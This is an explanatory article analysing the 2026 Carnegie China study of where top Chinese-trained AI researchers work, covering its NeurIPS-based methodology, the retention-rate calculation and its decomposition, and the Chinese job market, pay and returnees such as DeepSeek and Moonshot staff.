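# Why more Chinese AI graduates are staying in China: the 2026 Carnegie China study and the explanations for its finding

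## What the study counted and what it found

In 2025, 69 percent of top AI researchers with undergraduate degrees from China were working in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published these figures on September 23, 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which counts where leading AI researchers studied and where they now work. A few years earlier, Chinese researchers usually went to the United States. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) found that nearly 60 percent of Chinese-born researchers with papers at one of the field's main conferences in 2018 had gone to graduate school in the United States. About 59 percent worked at American institutions and 33 percent at Chinese ones.

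Ma and Yang suggest two likely causes for the change. Graduates can find jobs more easily in China's booming AI industry, and tighter visa rules make it harder for them, particularly graduate students in science and engineering, to come to the United States. The count does not test either cause, since it records where people work, not why. *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a story from the South Korean news agency Yonhap carried by Herald Economy, gave the two causes as the study's explanation and left out the word "likely".

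Carnegie China is a Singapore-based research center of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Ma directs Carnegie China, according to the event page for NCUSCR's *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), a talk he gave in October to the National Committee on United States–China Relations. He and Yang were continuing the Global AI Talent Tracker, a series launched in June 2020 by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, because, it said, debates over national AI capabilities had lacked good data (MacroPolo, 2020). Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee compiled the first edition. They recorded each researcher's undergraduate university, graduate school and current employer, according to the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*.

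A second edition came out in 2023 and covered the December 2022 conference. Its data are the source of the 57 percent figure for 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, but its website remains online as an archive. Carnegie China's study is version 3.0 of the tracker. Ma and Yang call the series the only continuous study of elite AI talent over the last six years. Much of its value comes from that continuity, because a single count could show where Chinese graduates work but not whether the pattern had changed.

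### One conference, 25,677 authors

All three editions draw on the same conference. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a yearly meeting on machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's language models. Researchers in this field publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals. They submit full papers, which other researchers review, and the organizers reject most of them. NeurIPS accepted 25.6 percent of submissions in 2022, up from 21.6 percent in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Because of this selectivity, MacroPolo treated researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers, though an acceptance rate measures only the share of papers accepted. Ma and Yang call the same group the "Navy Seals" of the field.

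A "top AI researcher" in this series is therefore anyone with their name on an accepted paper. That includes a doctoral student listed fifth among eight authors, but not an engineer who trains a leading company's best model and publishes nothing. Ma and Yang defend this measure because it allows like-for-like comparison over time, captures the people most likely to advance the technology, and extends existing data. MacroPolo was more guarded at the start, noting in its 2019 analysis that NeurIPS is just one conference and that a fuller picture would also need citation counts, other conferences and machine-learning contests.

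MacroPolo also tracked a much narrower tier, which for the 2018 conference was the 113 authors whose papers the organizers chose for oral presentation. Ten of them were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. In 2022 the United States was still by far the leading destination for what MacroPolo called the top 2 percent. The 69 percent figure covers the broad group of accepted authors, and retention at the very top could be quite different.

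The 2025 NeurIPS conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors. To find out where these people had studied and worked, Ma and Yang used OpenReview, the website through which researchers submit papers to the conference. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that researchers report their own career histories there. Ma and Yang kept only the authors for whom they could trace both undergraduate and graduate records, which left 10,280 people, or 40 percent of the total. AI coding tools helped process the records, and people checked the results. The finished data traced each person's career from first degree to current employer.

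Earlier counts were far smaller. For its analysis of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo randomly selected 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and researched each one. The 2022 edition also used a random sample. It included 1,460 people with a Chinese first degree, according to Herald Economy. They made up 46.3 percent of the sample, which implies a total of about 3,150. The equivalent group in 2025 has 5,903 people. A sample of that size is much less affected by chance, but it was not drawn at random. It includes only authors with sufficiently complete records, who may differ from the rest.

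### Who counts as Chinese, and who counts as staying

Ma and Yang define a researcher's origin as the country of the university that granted their first degree, regardless of nationality. A student from Jakarta who took a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese, while a student from Shanghai who took one in Michigan counts as American. Ma and Yang call researchers with Chinese first degrees "Chinese-origin", but "Chinese-trained" is more accurate. In its 2019 analysis, MacroPolo used the location of a researcher's high school where it could find one, and the undergraduate university otherwise. It warned that using the undergraduate university would miss some people who had grown up in China and left for college.

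Place of work is the country of the researcher's current position. The retention rate combines the two:

retention rate = researchers with a first degree from a country who work in that country ÷ all researchers with a first degree from that country

Of the 5,903 people in the 2025 calculation for China, 1,847 worked in other countries and the other 4,056, or 68.7 percent, were in China. In 2022 the rate was 56.6 percent, or about 826 of 1,460 people. The calculation includes only NeurIPS authors, so a graduate who gave up research for banking is not counted. The two rates describe different groups, the 2022 authors and the 2025 authors, and do not track a single class of graduates over the three years.

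A hypothetical researcher, Lin, earns her first degree at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, moves to Illinois for a doctorate, and after six years there takes a job at a company in Beijing. In 2025 she has a paper at NeurIPS. Her Chinese first degree puts her in the denominator of the retention rate, and her job in China puts her in the numerator. Ma and Yang's method therefore counts her as retained, just like a classmate who never left Hangzhou. If Lin had stayed in Illinois to work, she would have counted as a loss to China. If she then moved back a year before the next edition, her return would count as a gain in retention, even though she had left China.

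The rate counts both graduates who never went abroad and those who returned, so it covers more than Ma and Yang's phrase "staying put" suggests. The difference matters for any argument about causes. A student who could not get an American visa counts toward the 69 percent, and so does an experienced engineer whom a Beijing company hired away from California. The career histories include graduate school, so the underlying data could distinguish Lin from her classmate, although the 69 percent figure alone cannot.

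The study's takeaways also do not define "working in China" precisely. Ma and Yang write that they kept the methodology of the previous editions, so MacroPolo's practice is the best available guide, but that practice changed. In its 2019 analysis, MacroPolo assigned people by the location of their employer's headquarters. For example, it counted staff at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. By the 2022 edition, it appears to have used the location of the office instead. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a set of notes to that edition, includes the staff of Google's laboratories in London and Zurich in Europe's AI workforce. If Ma and Yang also used office location, Microsoft's researchers in Beijing count as retained, and hiring by foreign companies in China raises the retention rate just as hiring by Chinese companies does.

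Hong Kong raises a similar problem. MacroPolo's 2019 rule treated institutions headquartered there as Chinese, so a mainland graduate who moved to Hong Kong for a research post would count as having stayed in China. The 2025 results are consistent with that rule but don't prove it was used. Herald Economy lists the six largest places of work as China, the United States, Europe, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Hong Kong is not listed separately, so either its researchers are included in the Chinese total or the sample has fewer of them than the 271 in Singapore.

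How the study counts doctoral students probably matters most, because so many NeurIPS papers come from universities. MacroPolo's 2019 analysis recorded where authors "study or work today", so it counted a doctoral student at Tsinghua as being in China. If the 2025 count does the same, then for part of the sample the retention rate measures where graduates went for a doctorate, not where they took a job. The rate would also respond faster to policy. A graduate who was refused an American student visa and enrolled in Shanghai instead would count as retained once their first paper was accepted, perhaps a year or two later. If the count leaves students out, the refusal would not affect the rate until after the doctorate, and much of the change between 2022 and 2025 would have to come from decisions people made well before 2022 or from people changing jobs.

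### The results

The table gives the main results, in percentages, for the four places whose retention rates Carnegie China highlighted. The first three columns of figures show shares of all researchers in the sample, and the last shows the retention rate.

| | First degree there, 2022 | First degree there, 2025 | Working there, 2025 | Retention rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.8 | 13.3 | 34.2 | 88.7 |
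| South Korea | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 77.2 |
| China | 46.3 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 68.7 |
| Europe | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 60.1 |

The numbers come from Carnegie China, as reported by Herald Economy. Europe's share by place of work excludes the United Kingdom, which is listed separately at 3.0 percent.

China keeps a larger share of the researchers who took a first degree there than it used to, and it has moved ahead of Europe. It still trails the United States, which keeps almost nine in ten, and South Korea, which keeps more than three in four. Chinese-trained researchers who leave China are still most likely to be in the United States, but the share of all Chinese-trained researchers working there fell from 31.8 percent in 2022 to 21.2 percent in 2025. The share working in all other countries combined barely changed, going from 11.6 to 10.1 percent. Most of the 12-point rise in China therefore corresponds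 to the fall of nearly 11 points in the United States, and a good explanation has to account for why the fall was concentrated there. A general loss of interest in living abroad would presumably have reduced the numbers going to Singapore, Britain and Canada as well.

Researchers in many countries were already becoming less mobile before 2022. In the second edition, MacroPolo found that 42 percent of top researchers were working outside their own country, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Nearly all Indian-trained researchers were abroad in 2019, but by 2022 one-fifth were working in India. Whatever caused this wider trend may also have contributed to China's rise after 2022, in which case causes specific to China and the United States explain only part of that rise.

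The ranking of institutions by number of authors shifted in the same direction. In 2022, Google ranked first, and the top ten consisted of eight American institutions and two Chinese ones, Tsinghua and Peking University. In 2025, Peking University ranked first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third. Five of the top ten were Chinese universities and four were American institutions, including Google, which ranked seventh and was the only company.

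Most headlines were about a different finding, that more top researchers now work in China than in the United States. The Information reported in *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* that China's share of all top researchers rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. The United States still gains more researchers from abroad than any other country, and China still loses the most. The Information attributed China's new lead to researchers increasingly choosing to stay and work at home. The higher retention rate must have contributed, but Chinese universities also supplied a much larger part of the sample in 2025 than in 2022. That would have raised China's share even if graduates had been no more inclined to stay than before.

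## How much of China's lead comes from graduates staying

Slightly less than half of the rise in China's share of top AI researchers between 2022 and 2025 came from a higher retention rate. Most of the rest came from China training a larger share of the world's top researchers. News coverage tended to merge the two changes, as The Information did when it attributed China's lead to researchers choosing to stay, but they have different causes. Visa rules and job offers mainly affect where graduates go, while the supply of Chinese-trained researchers depends more on how many people Chinese universities teach and how many of those go on to publish.

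China's lead is fairly small. Herald Economy reports that 4,174 of the 10,280 people in the 2025 sample work in China and 3,514 in the United States, a difference of 660. If everyone worked in the country where they took their first degree, China would have 57.4 percent of the sample and the United States 13.3 percent. Migration narrows that gap, lowering China's share to 40.6 percent and raising the American share to 34.2 percent. In 2022, migration raised the American share from 19.8 percent by first degree to 46.4 percent by workplace, well ahead of China's.

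### Splitting the rise in two

Of the 4,174 researchers working in China in 2025, 4,056 took their first degree there and 118 took it elsewhere.

Those 118 people are 1.1 percent of the sample, up from about 0.9 percent in 2022, so recruitment from abroad supplied only about 0.3 of the 13.5 percentage points that China gained. Some of the 118 may be Chinese citizens who went to college overseas. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a visa for scientists and generous research grants that China introduced in the past two years, but these could account for very little of the rise.

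The other 13.2 points came from Chinese-trained researchers working in China. Their share of the whole sample is the product of two numbers:

Chinese-trained researchers in China, as a share of the sample = Chinese-trained share of the sample × retention rate

2022: 46.3% × 56.6% = 26.2%

2025: 57.4% × 68.7% = 39.4%

Both numbers on the right went up. They are multiplied together, so the effect of each depends on the level of the other. For example, an extra percentage point of retention adds more researchers when the Chinese-trained group is larger. A common way to separate the two effects is to multiply the change in each number by the average of the other's starting and final levels.

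Larger Chinese-trained share: 11.1 points × 62.65% ≈ 7.0 points

Higher retention rate: 12.1 points × 51.85% ≈ 6.3 points

About 7 points came from China training a larger share of the sample, and about 6 came from more of those researchers working in China. These figures are averages, by convention, because the result depends on which change is counted first. The training change accounts for between 6.3 and 7.6 points, and the change in where researchers work accounts for between 5.6 and 6.9. The ranges overlap, so the split can be called roughly even, but we can't say with confidence which part was bigger.

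The result also depends on the accuracy of the Chinese-trained share. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites data from The Economist in which half of the researchers presenting at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China. If the true figure for first degrees were 50 percent rather than 57.4, and the 2022 figure were unchanged, the first part would shrink to about 2 points and the second would stay close to 6. A different method might well have produced a lower figure for 2022 too, so this is only a rough test of how sensitive the split is to that share.

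An expansion of AI teaching is one likely source of the larger Chinese-trained share. In WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, a New York Times story from 2024, Damien Ma, then managing director of MacroPolo, said China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs since 2018, over 300 of them at its most elite universities. He cautioned that many of the programs taught industrial applications of AI rather than the technology behind chatbots. The timing fits, since a student who entered one of the first programs in 2018 would normally have graduated in 2022 and could have been a doctoral student with a NeurIPS paper by 2025. But many of the new authors may have studied mathematics or ordinary computer science instead, so the timing doesn't prove that these programs produced them.

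### What if only one had changed?

If the retention rate had stayed at 56.6 percent and everything else about the 2025 sample had been the same, about 3,341 Chinese-trained researchers would have been working in China, 715 fewer than the study found. China's share of the sample would have been 33.6 percent instead of 40.6. China's lead over the United States was 660 people, so it would have disappeared even if none of the 715 had gone there. If Chinese-trained researchers had also worked in the United States at the 2022 rate, the American share would have been about 40 percent.

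If retention had risen as it did but China had still trained only 46.3 percent of the sample, China's share would have been about 33 percent and the American share about 39 percent, assuming the 2022 mix of first degrees and the 2025 pattern of where each group works. On these assumptions, China needed both higher retention and a larger share of the sample trained in China to overtake the United States, because either change alone would have left it about six or seven points behind.

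These calculations assume that the Chinese-trained share and the retention rate can change independently, which is doubtful. If universities in Beijing and Shanghai doubled their doctoral places and filled them with local graduates who began publishing at NeurIPS, some of those graduates would otherwise have gone to Illinois or Toronto. Others would have stayed in China anyway, in jobs that don't lead to conference papers, and never entered the sample. Adding this second group raises both the Chinese-trained share and the retention rate, even though its members would have lived in China in either case. The 6 points therefore cannot be read as the effect of graduates changing their minds about leaving. For the same reason, the United States would not necessarily have ended up with a 40 percent share if it had kept its visa rules of a decade ago.

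### A falling rate and a rising share

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in the United States fell from 31.8 percent in 2022 to 21.2 percent in 2025, but their share of all top researchers there rose by 4 percentage points. Ma and Yang cite this increase as evidence that the country remains a strong draw for Chinese talent.

Both can be true because the first percentage is the share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in America, while the second is the share of researchers in America who were trained in China. The total number of Chinese-trained researchers grew very quickly, and the total number of researchers in America grew more slowly. In 2022, Chinese-trained researchers in America were 14.7 percent of the whole sample (31.8 percent of the 46.3 percent who were trained in China). All researchers in America were 46.4 percent of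 the sample, so 32 percent of them were Chinese-trained. In 2025 the two figures were 12.2 and 34.2 percent, so the Chinese-trained share of researchers in America rose to 36 percent. Chinese-trained researchers in America fell by about a sixth as a share of the sample, while all other researchers in America fell by almost a third.

IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a report from an Indian news agency, credits Ma with saying that "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States" had increased. A reader could easily take this to mean that a larger fraction of Chinese researchers now go to America, but that fraction fell by a third.

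These figures are all shares, so they don't show whether the number of Chinese-trained researchers in the United States rose or fell. Calculating that requires the total number of authors in each year. Carnegie China gives 25,677 for 2025, but neither MacroPolo nor the conference's fact sheet gives a total for 2022, so the 2022 total has to be estimated from the number of papers.

The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2022) lists 2,905 accepted papers, while MacroPolo reported 2,671. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) lists 5,290 and Carnegie China 5,823. The counts probably differ because they include different conference tracks. The number of papers roughly doubled, whether one compares the two lower figures or the two higher ones.

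If papers had as many authors on average in 2022 as in 2025, about 4.4 for each paper, the 2022 conference had roughly 12,800 authors. Applying the sample's percentages to these totals gives the following estimates:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-trained, working in China | 3,400 | 10,100 | 3.0 times |
| Chinese-trained, working in the United States | 1,900 | 3,100 | 1.7 times |
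| All others working in the United States | 4,100 | 5,700 | 1.4 times |

On this estimate, the number of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors in the United States grew by about two-thirds. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because they assume that authors whose careers Carnegie China could not trace resemble those it could. It is much more certain that the number grew. It could have fallen only if the 2022 conference had more than about 21,000 authors, or seven per paper. The 2019 sample had 675 authors on 175 papers, fewer than four per paper.

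*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) separates the growth in computer science papers into growth in the number of authors and growth in output per author, and finds that new authors supplied most of the increase between 2022 and 2025. The study covers computer science as a whole, not NeurIPS specifically, but it suggests that the doubling of papers at NeurIPS came mainly from more people publishing rather than from the same people writing twice as many.

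So the United States probably has more Chinese-trained researchers than it did in 2022, but it has still lost ground to China in attracting them. Carnegie China found 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022, which is consistent with this. The ratio includes researchers regardless of when they moved, so it doesn't measure recent migration. The change is also based on very few American-trained researchers in China. The ratios imply about 42 in the 2025 sample and about 10 in the smaller 2022 sample.

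### Back to 2019

The retention rate rose more between 2019 and 2022 than between 2022 and 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) re-examines data from the 2019 conference that Matt Sheehan had helped compile. Of the researchers with first degrees from China, 37 percent were at Chinese institutions in 2019 and 56 percent were at American ones. The table compares the paper's figures, in percentages, with Carnegie China's for 2022 and 2025. The 2022 and 2025 figures in the last row are calculated from the others.

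| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-trained share of all researchers | 29 | 46.3 | 57.4 |
| Chinese-trained researchers working in China | 37 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Chinese-trained researchers working in the United States | 56 | 31.8 | 21.2 |
| All researchers working in China | 11 | 27.1 | 40.6 |
| All researchers working in the United States | 59 | 46.4 | 34.2 |
| Chinese-trained share of researchers in the United States | 27 | 32 | 36 |

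Retention rose by about 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. The AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 therefore cannot explain most of the increase. The first period included the pandemic, when travel between China and the United States was difficult, and the early American restrictions on Chinese students. The 2019 sample had fewer than 200 Chinese-trained researchers, so the 20-point figure is a rough estimate.

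The same method of averages gives a similar split for the earlier period. Between 2019 and 2022, Chinese-trained researchers working in China rose from about 11 to 26 percent of the sample. About 8 points of that rise came from the larger share of researchers trained in China and about 7 from higher retention. Over the full six years, the larger share accounts for about 15 points and higher retention for about 14.

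### Two versions of 2022

Sources differ on where top researchers worked in 2022. When MacroPolo's second edition came out, WRAL TechWire reported that about 42 percent worked in the United States, and Sheehan and Zhuang give 28 percent for Chinese institutions. Carnegie China's figures for the same year are 46 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. The American share has fallen 12 points from Carnegie China's 2022 figure, but only 8 from the older one.

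None of these sources explains the difference, but they may assign researchers to countries in different ways. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) used the employer's headquarters for some results and the researcher's physical location for others. By location, 34 percent of Chinese-trained researchers were in China in 2019, three percentage points below the share at Chinese institutions. If the two versions of the 2022 figures switched from location to headquarters, the American share could have risen because it would now include researchers at American companies' laboratories abroad.

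A new rule about workplaces can't be the whole explanation, because it would not change where anyone went to college, and the figures for first degrees differ too. WRAL TechWire put the American-trained share at about 18 percent and MacroPolo put the Chinese-trained share at 47 percent, while Carnegie China has 19.8 and 46.3 percent. Carnegie China may have revised the 2022 records or dropped people with incomplete ones, as it did for 2025.

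The 57 percent retention rate for 2022 is reasonably well supported under either version. Sheehan and Zhuang noted in December 2025 that the second edition had published no figure for it, but the rate can be estimated from the older numbers. If 28 percent of researchers worked in China and nearly all of them were Chinese-trained, as in Carnegie China's data, dividing the Chinese-trained share by the 47 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees gives a rate of about 58 percent.

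Ma and Yang call the United States a magnet for Chinese talent, citing a 4-point rise in the Chinese-trained share of its top researchers, but that rise depends on Carnegie China's newer baseline for 2022. Carnegie China's data imply that the share was 32 percent that year, while WRAL TechWire reported that it was 38 percent. Measured from 38 percent, the share fell slightly, to 36 percent in 2025. That is still well above the 27 percent of 2019, whichever 2022 figure is right.

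## The case that Chinese labs and companies give graduates reason to stay

Five or ten years ago, there were few chances to do the most advanced AI research in China. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that Chinese companies and universities have since caught up so quickly that graduates no longer have to move abroad or work in a second language to do it. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma similarly calls the AI industry that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built "formidable" and says its pay is "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's.

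None of the three says that Chinese opportunities explain everything, and Ma describes the change as both a push and a pull. But if they are right, graduates who stay in China no longer give up much money or the chance to work on leading models, so they can choose based on other things, such as wanting to live near family.

### More jobs, and jobs for beginners

Chinese recruitment sites show AI job postings growing, but by very different amounts. On Boss Zhipin, the average number of new AI postings each month grew by 8.5 percent in 2023, 36.5 percent in 2024 and 74.1 percent in 2025, according to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). The 2025 average was therefore about 2.6 times the 2022 level. Maimai, a professional networking site, counted 29 times as many new AI postings in July 2025 as in January 2024, according to TechNode's *Data showed AI job postings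 surge 29 fold* (2025).

Boss Zhipin's figures are probably the better guide, because two other sites found similar growth. Liepin recorded 55 percent more AI postings in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China's AI Jobs Boom While Top Graduates Take Fallback Roles* (2025). Zhaopin reported that AI openings rose 43 percent in 2025 and that openings for algorithm engineers, who design and train models, rose 110 percent, according to Caixin's *China's Labor Market Pivots Toward AI and Service Sectors* (2026).

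The growth was uneven. According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, AI postings in mainland China boomed in 2021 and 2022, then fell sharply in 2023. Boss Zhipin's data show a small rise in 2023, but by either measure hiring was weak in the first year after ChatGPT's release. The earlier boom supports the case that opportunities in China encouraged graduates to stay, because it came during the years when retention rose fastest.

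Garen Zhou, a computing graduate of Peking University, chose to stay in China during that boom. He had deferred his studies in the United States because of the pandemic and took an internship at Ubiquant, a Chinese hedge fund that was offering top new graduates as much as $300,000 a year. After a year he became a permanent employee and gave up his place at Johns Hopkins University. He told Fortune (*China's hedge funds are trying to outcompete Wall Street*, 2021) that he was gaining more knowledge and money from the job than he would from studying in America. But he might never have applied to Ubiquant if the pandemic hadn't delayed his departure.

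General counts of job postings include many jobs that no NeurIPS author would want. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) looked only at leading developers. They examined openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. They read the job descriptions for clues to each company's strategy and compared the experience required for technical jobs with the requirements at four American labs.

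The Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of work experience, and the American labs asked for 5.5. Part of this gap comes from campus recruitment, which made up nearly 20 percent of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles. Wu and colleagues assumed that these postings required no experience. Among postings that gave an explicit number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, still about two years below the American one.

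Lower requirements matter because many Chinese-trained researchers who go abroad leave for graduate school soon after their first degree. A company that recruits on campus can make an offer just as a student is deciding whether to go. ByteDance's Top Seed program targets current students and recent graduates. Meituan, best known for food delivery, recruits year-round through its "Beidou Program" for fields including foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, according to China Services Info's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles*. The Education Ministry also encourages campus hiring, through campaigns that aim to give every graduate looking for work at least five job listings.

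Many of these jobs are also close to the universities that train the applicants. Wu and colleagues found that 93 percent of postings with a stated location listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63 percent listed Beijing. A Tsinghua graduate can therefore apply to several leading labs without leaving Beijing.

The study is good evidence that leading Chinese companies want beginners, but weaker evidence that jobs have become easier to get. It covers a single point in time, so it can't show how requirements have changed since 2022. Job postings also don't show how many people each company hired.

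### What the jobs pay

Ma compared pay at companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot to Silicon Valley's, but typical AI salaries in China are far lower than those at the top. The table's first two rows come from Liepin and Maimai. The third comes from a startup founder quoted in Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom*, and the fourth from ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The last row is about one man, Guo Daya, whom ByteDance hired from DeepSeek. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) took the figure from a Chinese business outlet that cited unnamed sources.

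| Whose pay | Yuan a year | Dollars a year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for AI jobs on Liepin, 2025 | 333,000 | 48,000 |
| General range for AI jobs on Maimai, 2025 | 564,000 to 936,000 | 79,000 to 130,000 |
| New PhDs from top Peking and Tsinghua labs, 2026 | 2 million or more | 290,000 or more |
| Elite specialists, 2026 | up to 20 million | up to 2.8 million |
| Guo Daya, 2026 | up to 100 million | up to 14.7 million |

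For comparison, *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that American packages for top-level software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. OpenAI has since paid retention bonuses of as much as $1.5 million. A new Tsinghua PhD who earned 3 million yuan would make about $430,000, well below the American figure, but that figure is for senior engineers and the Chinese one is for a first job. At the next level up, the two countries' packages overlap.

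According to Index.vn's *China's AI talent returns from the United States*, hiring firms report that, after adjusting for tax and the cost of living, top researchers in China now earn more than their counterparts in Silicon Valley. These firms have a reason to favor China in the comparison, because they earn fees by persuading people to move. Headhunters in Beijing are already making this pitch to Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI, promising the pay of Silicon Valley without its problems, according to *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026).

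Much of the highest pay is in shares and options, whose value can change. The $14.7 million estimate for Guo depends on what his stock options turn out to be worth, so it isn't comparable to a salary of that size. The robot maker UBTech advertised a chief scientist job at $18 million, but one company's offer doesn't show what researchers usually receive.

Companies also use equity to keep ordinary staff. *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares to keep their engineers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chip designer Cambricon has granted shares to 85 percent of its workforce, and AMEC, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, to more than 97 percent. ByteDance has offered its AI team special stock options to prevent defections, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*. In late 2025, ByteDance also increased its bonus pool by 35 percent and its budget for pay rises by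 150 percent, tech360.tv (2025) reported.

ByteDance's rivals are the main reason for this spending. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, ByteDance's foundation-model unit, over the past year, and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. The moves to Tencent did not lower China's retention rate. A researcher who is unhappy at one leading company can now go to another without leaving the country.

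### DeepSeek

Good pay would do less to keep ambitious researchers in China if the best work were still done abroad. Chinese science has become much stronger. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* found that 27 percent of papers in elite science journals in 2022 had an author based in China, up from about 4 percent in 2003. In AI, the best-known example is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, which stunned its rivals when it released its R1 model in January 2025. According to The Economist, none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China.

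Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart have studied the careers of DeepSeek's researchers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Their first study, in April 2025, covered the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five papers. Among those whose affiliations they could trace, 55.2 percent had never been affiliated with an institution outside China.

*Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, published in June 2026, added two more papers and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 whose affiliations could be found, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on where the other 85 had worked, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent.

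Foreign experience seems more common among DeepSeek's most regular contributors than among its authors as a whole. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten have had entirely Chinese careers. This doesn't necessarily contradict The Economist's finding about R1, because someone can have an affiliation abroad without earning a degree there, and the two lists of people may differ. The 80 authors with any American affiliation, most of whom are now in China, are also the most accomplished group in the study, averaging 4,108 citations each.

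Johnston and Zegart's results show that a Chinese lab can do leading research when most of its staff have never worked or studied abroad. The results can't show what share of all Chinese graduates stay, because everyone in the study had worked on papers for a Chinese company. They also don't show why people stayed, since an author with an entirely Chinese career may have turned down an American university or failed to get a visa.

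DeepSeek's working conditions may be one reason graduates stay. Sun (2025) describes a company where employees can pursue projects they choose and have ample computing power. Explaining why researchers came, founder Liang Wenfeng said, "We are working on the most challenging problems." He has also said that DeepSeek hires for ability rather than experience.

Pan Zizheng chose DeepSeek over a chance to stay in Silicon Valley after an internship at Nvidia in 2023. *The Great AI Return* (2026), which retells his story from the Singaporean magazine ThinkChina, says he did so without hesitation. A little over a year later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The ThinkChina article, *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), presents DeepSeek's rise as proof that top Chinese researchers don't need an American employer to succeed. Pan joined before DeepSeek became famous,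 so its fame can't explain his choice, though it may well influence graduates who are choosing now.

### Yang Zhilin and other returnees

Yang Zhilin, a founder of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, trained in the United States. After taking his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, he finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, in four years rather than the usual six or so. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have taken postdoctoral positions at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled Yang saying he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't at least try to start a company.

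An Apple executive who heard that Yang was going home suggested he work in the company's Beijing office instead, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg article. Moonshot was worth $35 billion by the summer of 2026 and has applied to list in Hong Kong.

Yang shows what a returnee can achieve in China, but his return may not help explain the rise in retention since 2022. The Straits Times reports that he went back after his doctorate in 2019, while Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot. If the earlier date is right, he was already working in China by the 2022 count. He also left America before most of today's opportunities in China existed, and his company is now one of those opportunities for younger graduates.

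More recent returnees have had established companies to go to. Aliyeva reported in *Chinese giants pay big to attract AI specialists* that Tencent had hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. Less famous companies are attracting people from Silicon Valley too. Fortune reported in March 2025 that engineers had given up jobs there for positions in China, and that Manycore, a Hangzhou startup, planned to hire nearly 100 engineers. Fortune thought many of the applicants were probably Chinese students put off by uncertainty over American immigration rules, so US barriers may have contributed even to this hiring.

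Founders have other reasons to return. Shenzhen offers eligible entrepreneurs grants of up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), and Beijing's Yizhuang district offers housing and office space. Guo Yichen, an entrepreneur with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard, told Bloomberg that investors, local governments, employees and customers in China valued his background more than people in Silicon Valley would.

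Language may be part of the reason. 凤凰网 cites a 2013 study in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that found entrepreneurs in America with non-native accents were significantly less likely to get funding than similar founders without such accents. Guo would not appear in Carnegie China's count of Chinese-trained researchers, though, because he earned his first degree in America. He has also moved to Singapore and spends only half his time in Beijing.

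### Family, long hours and competition

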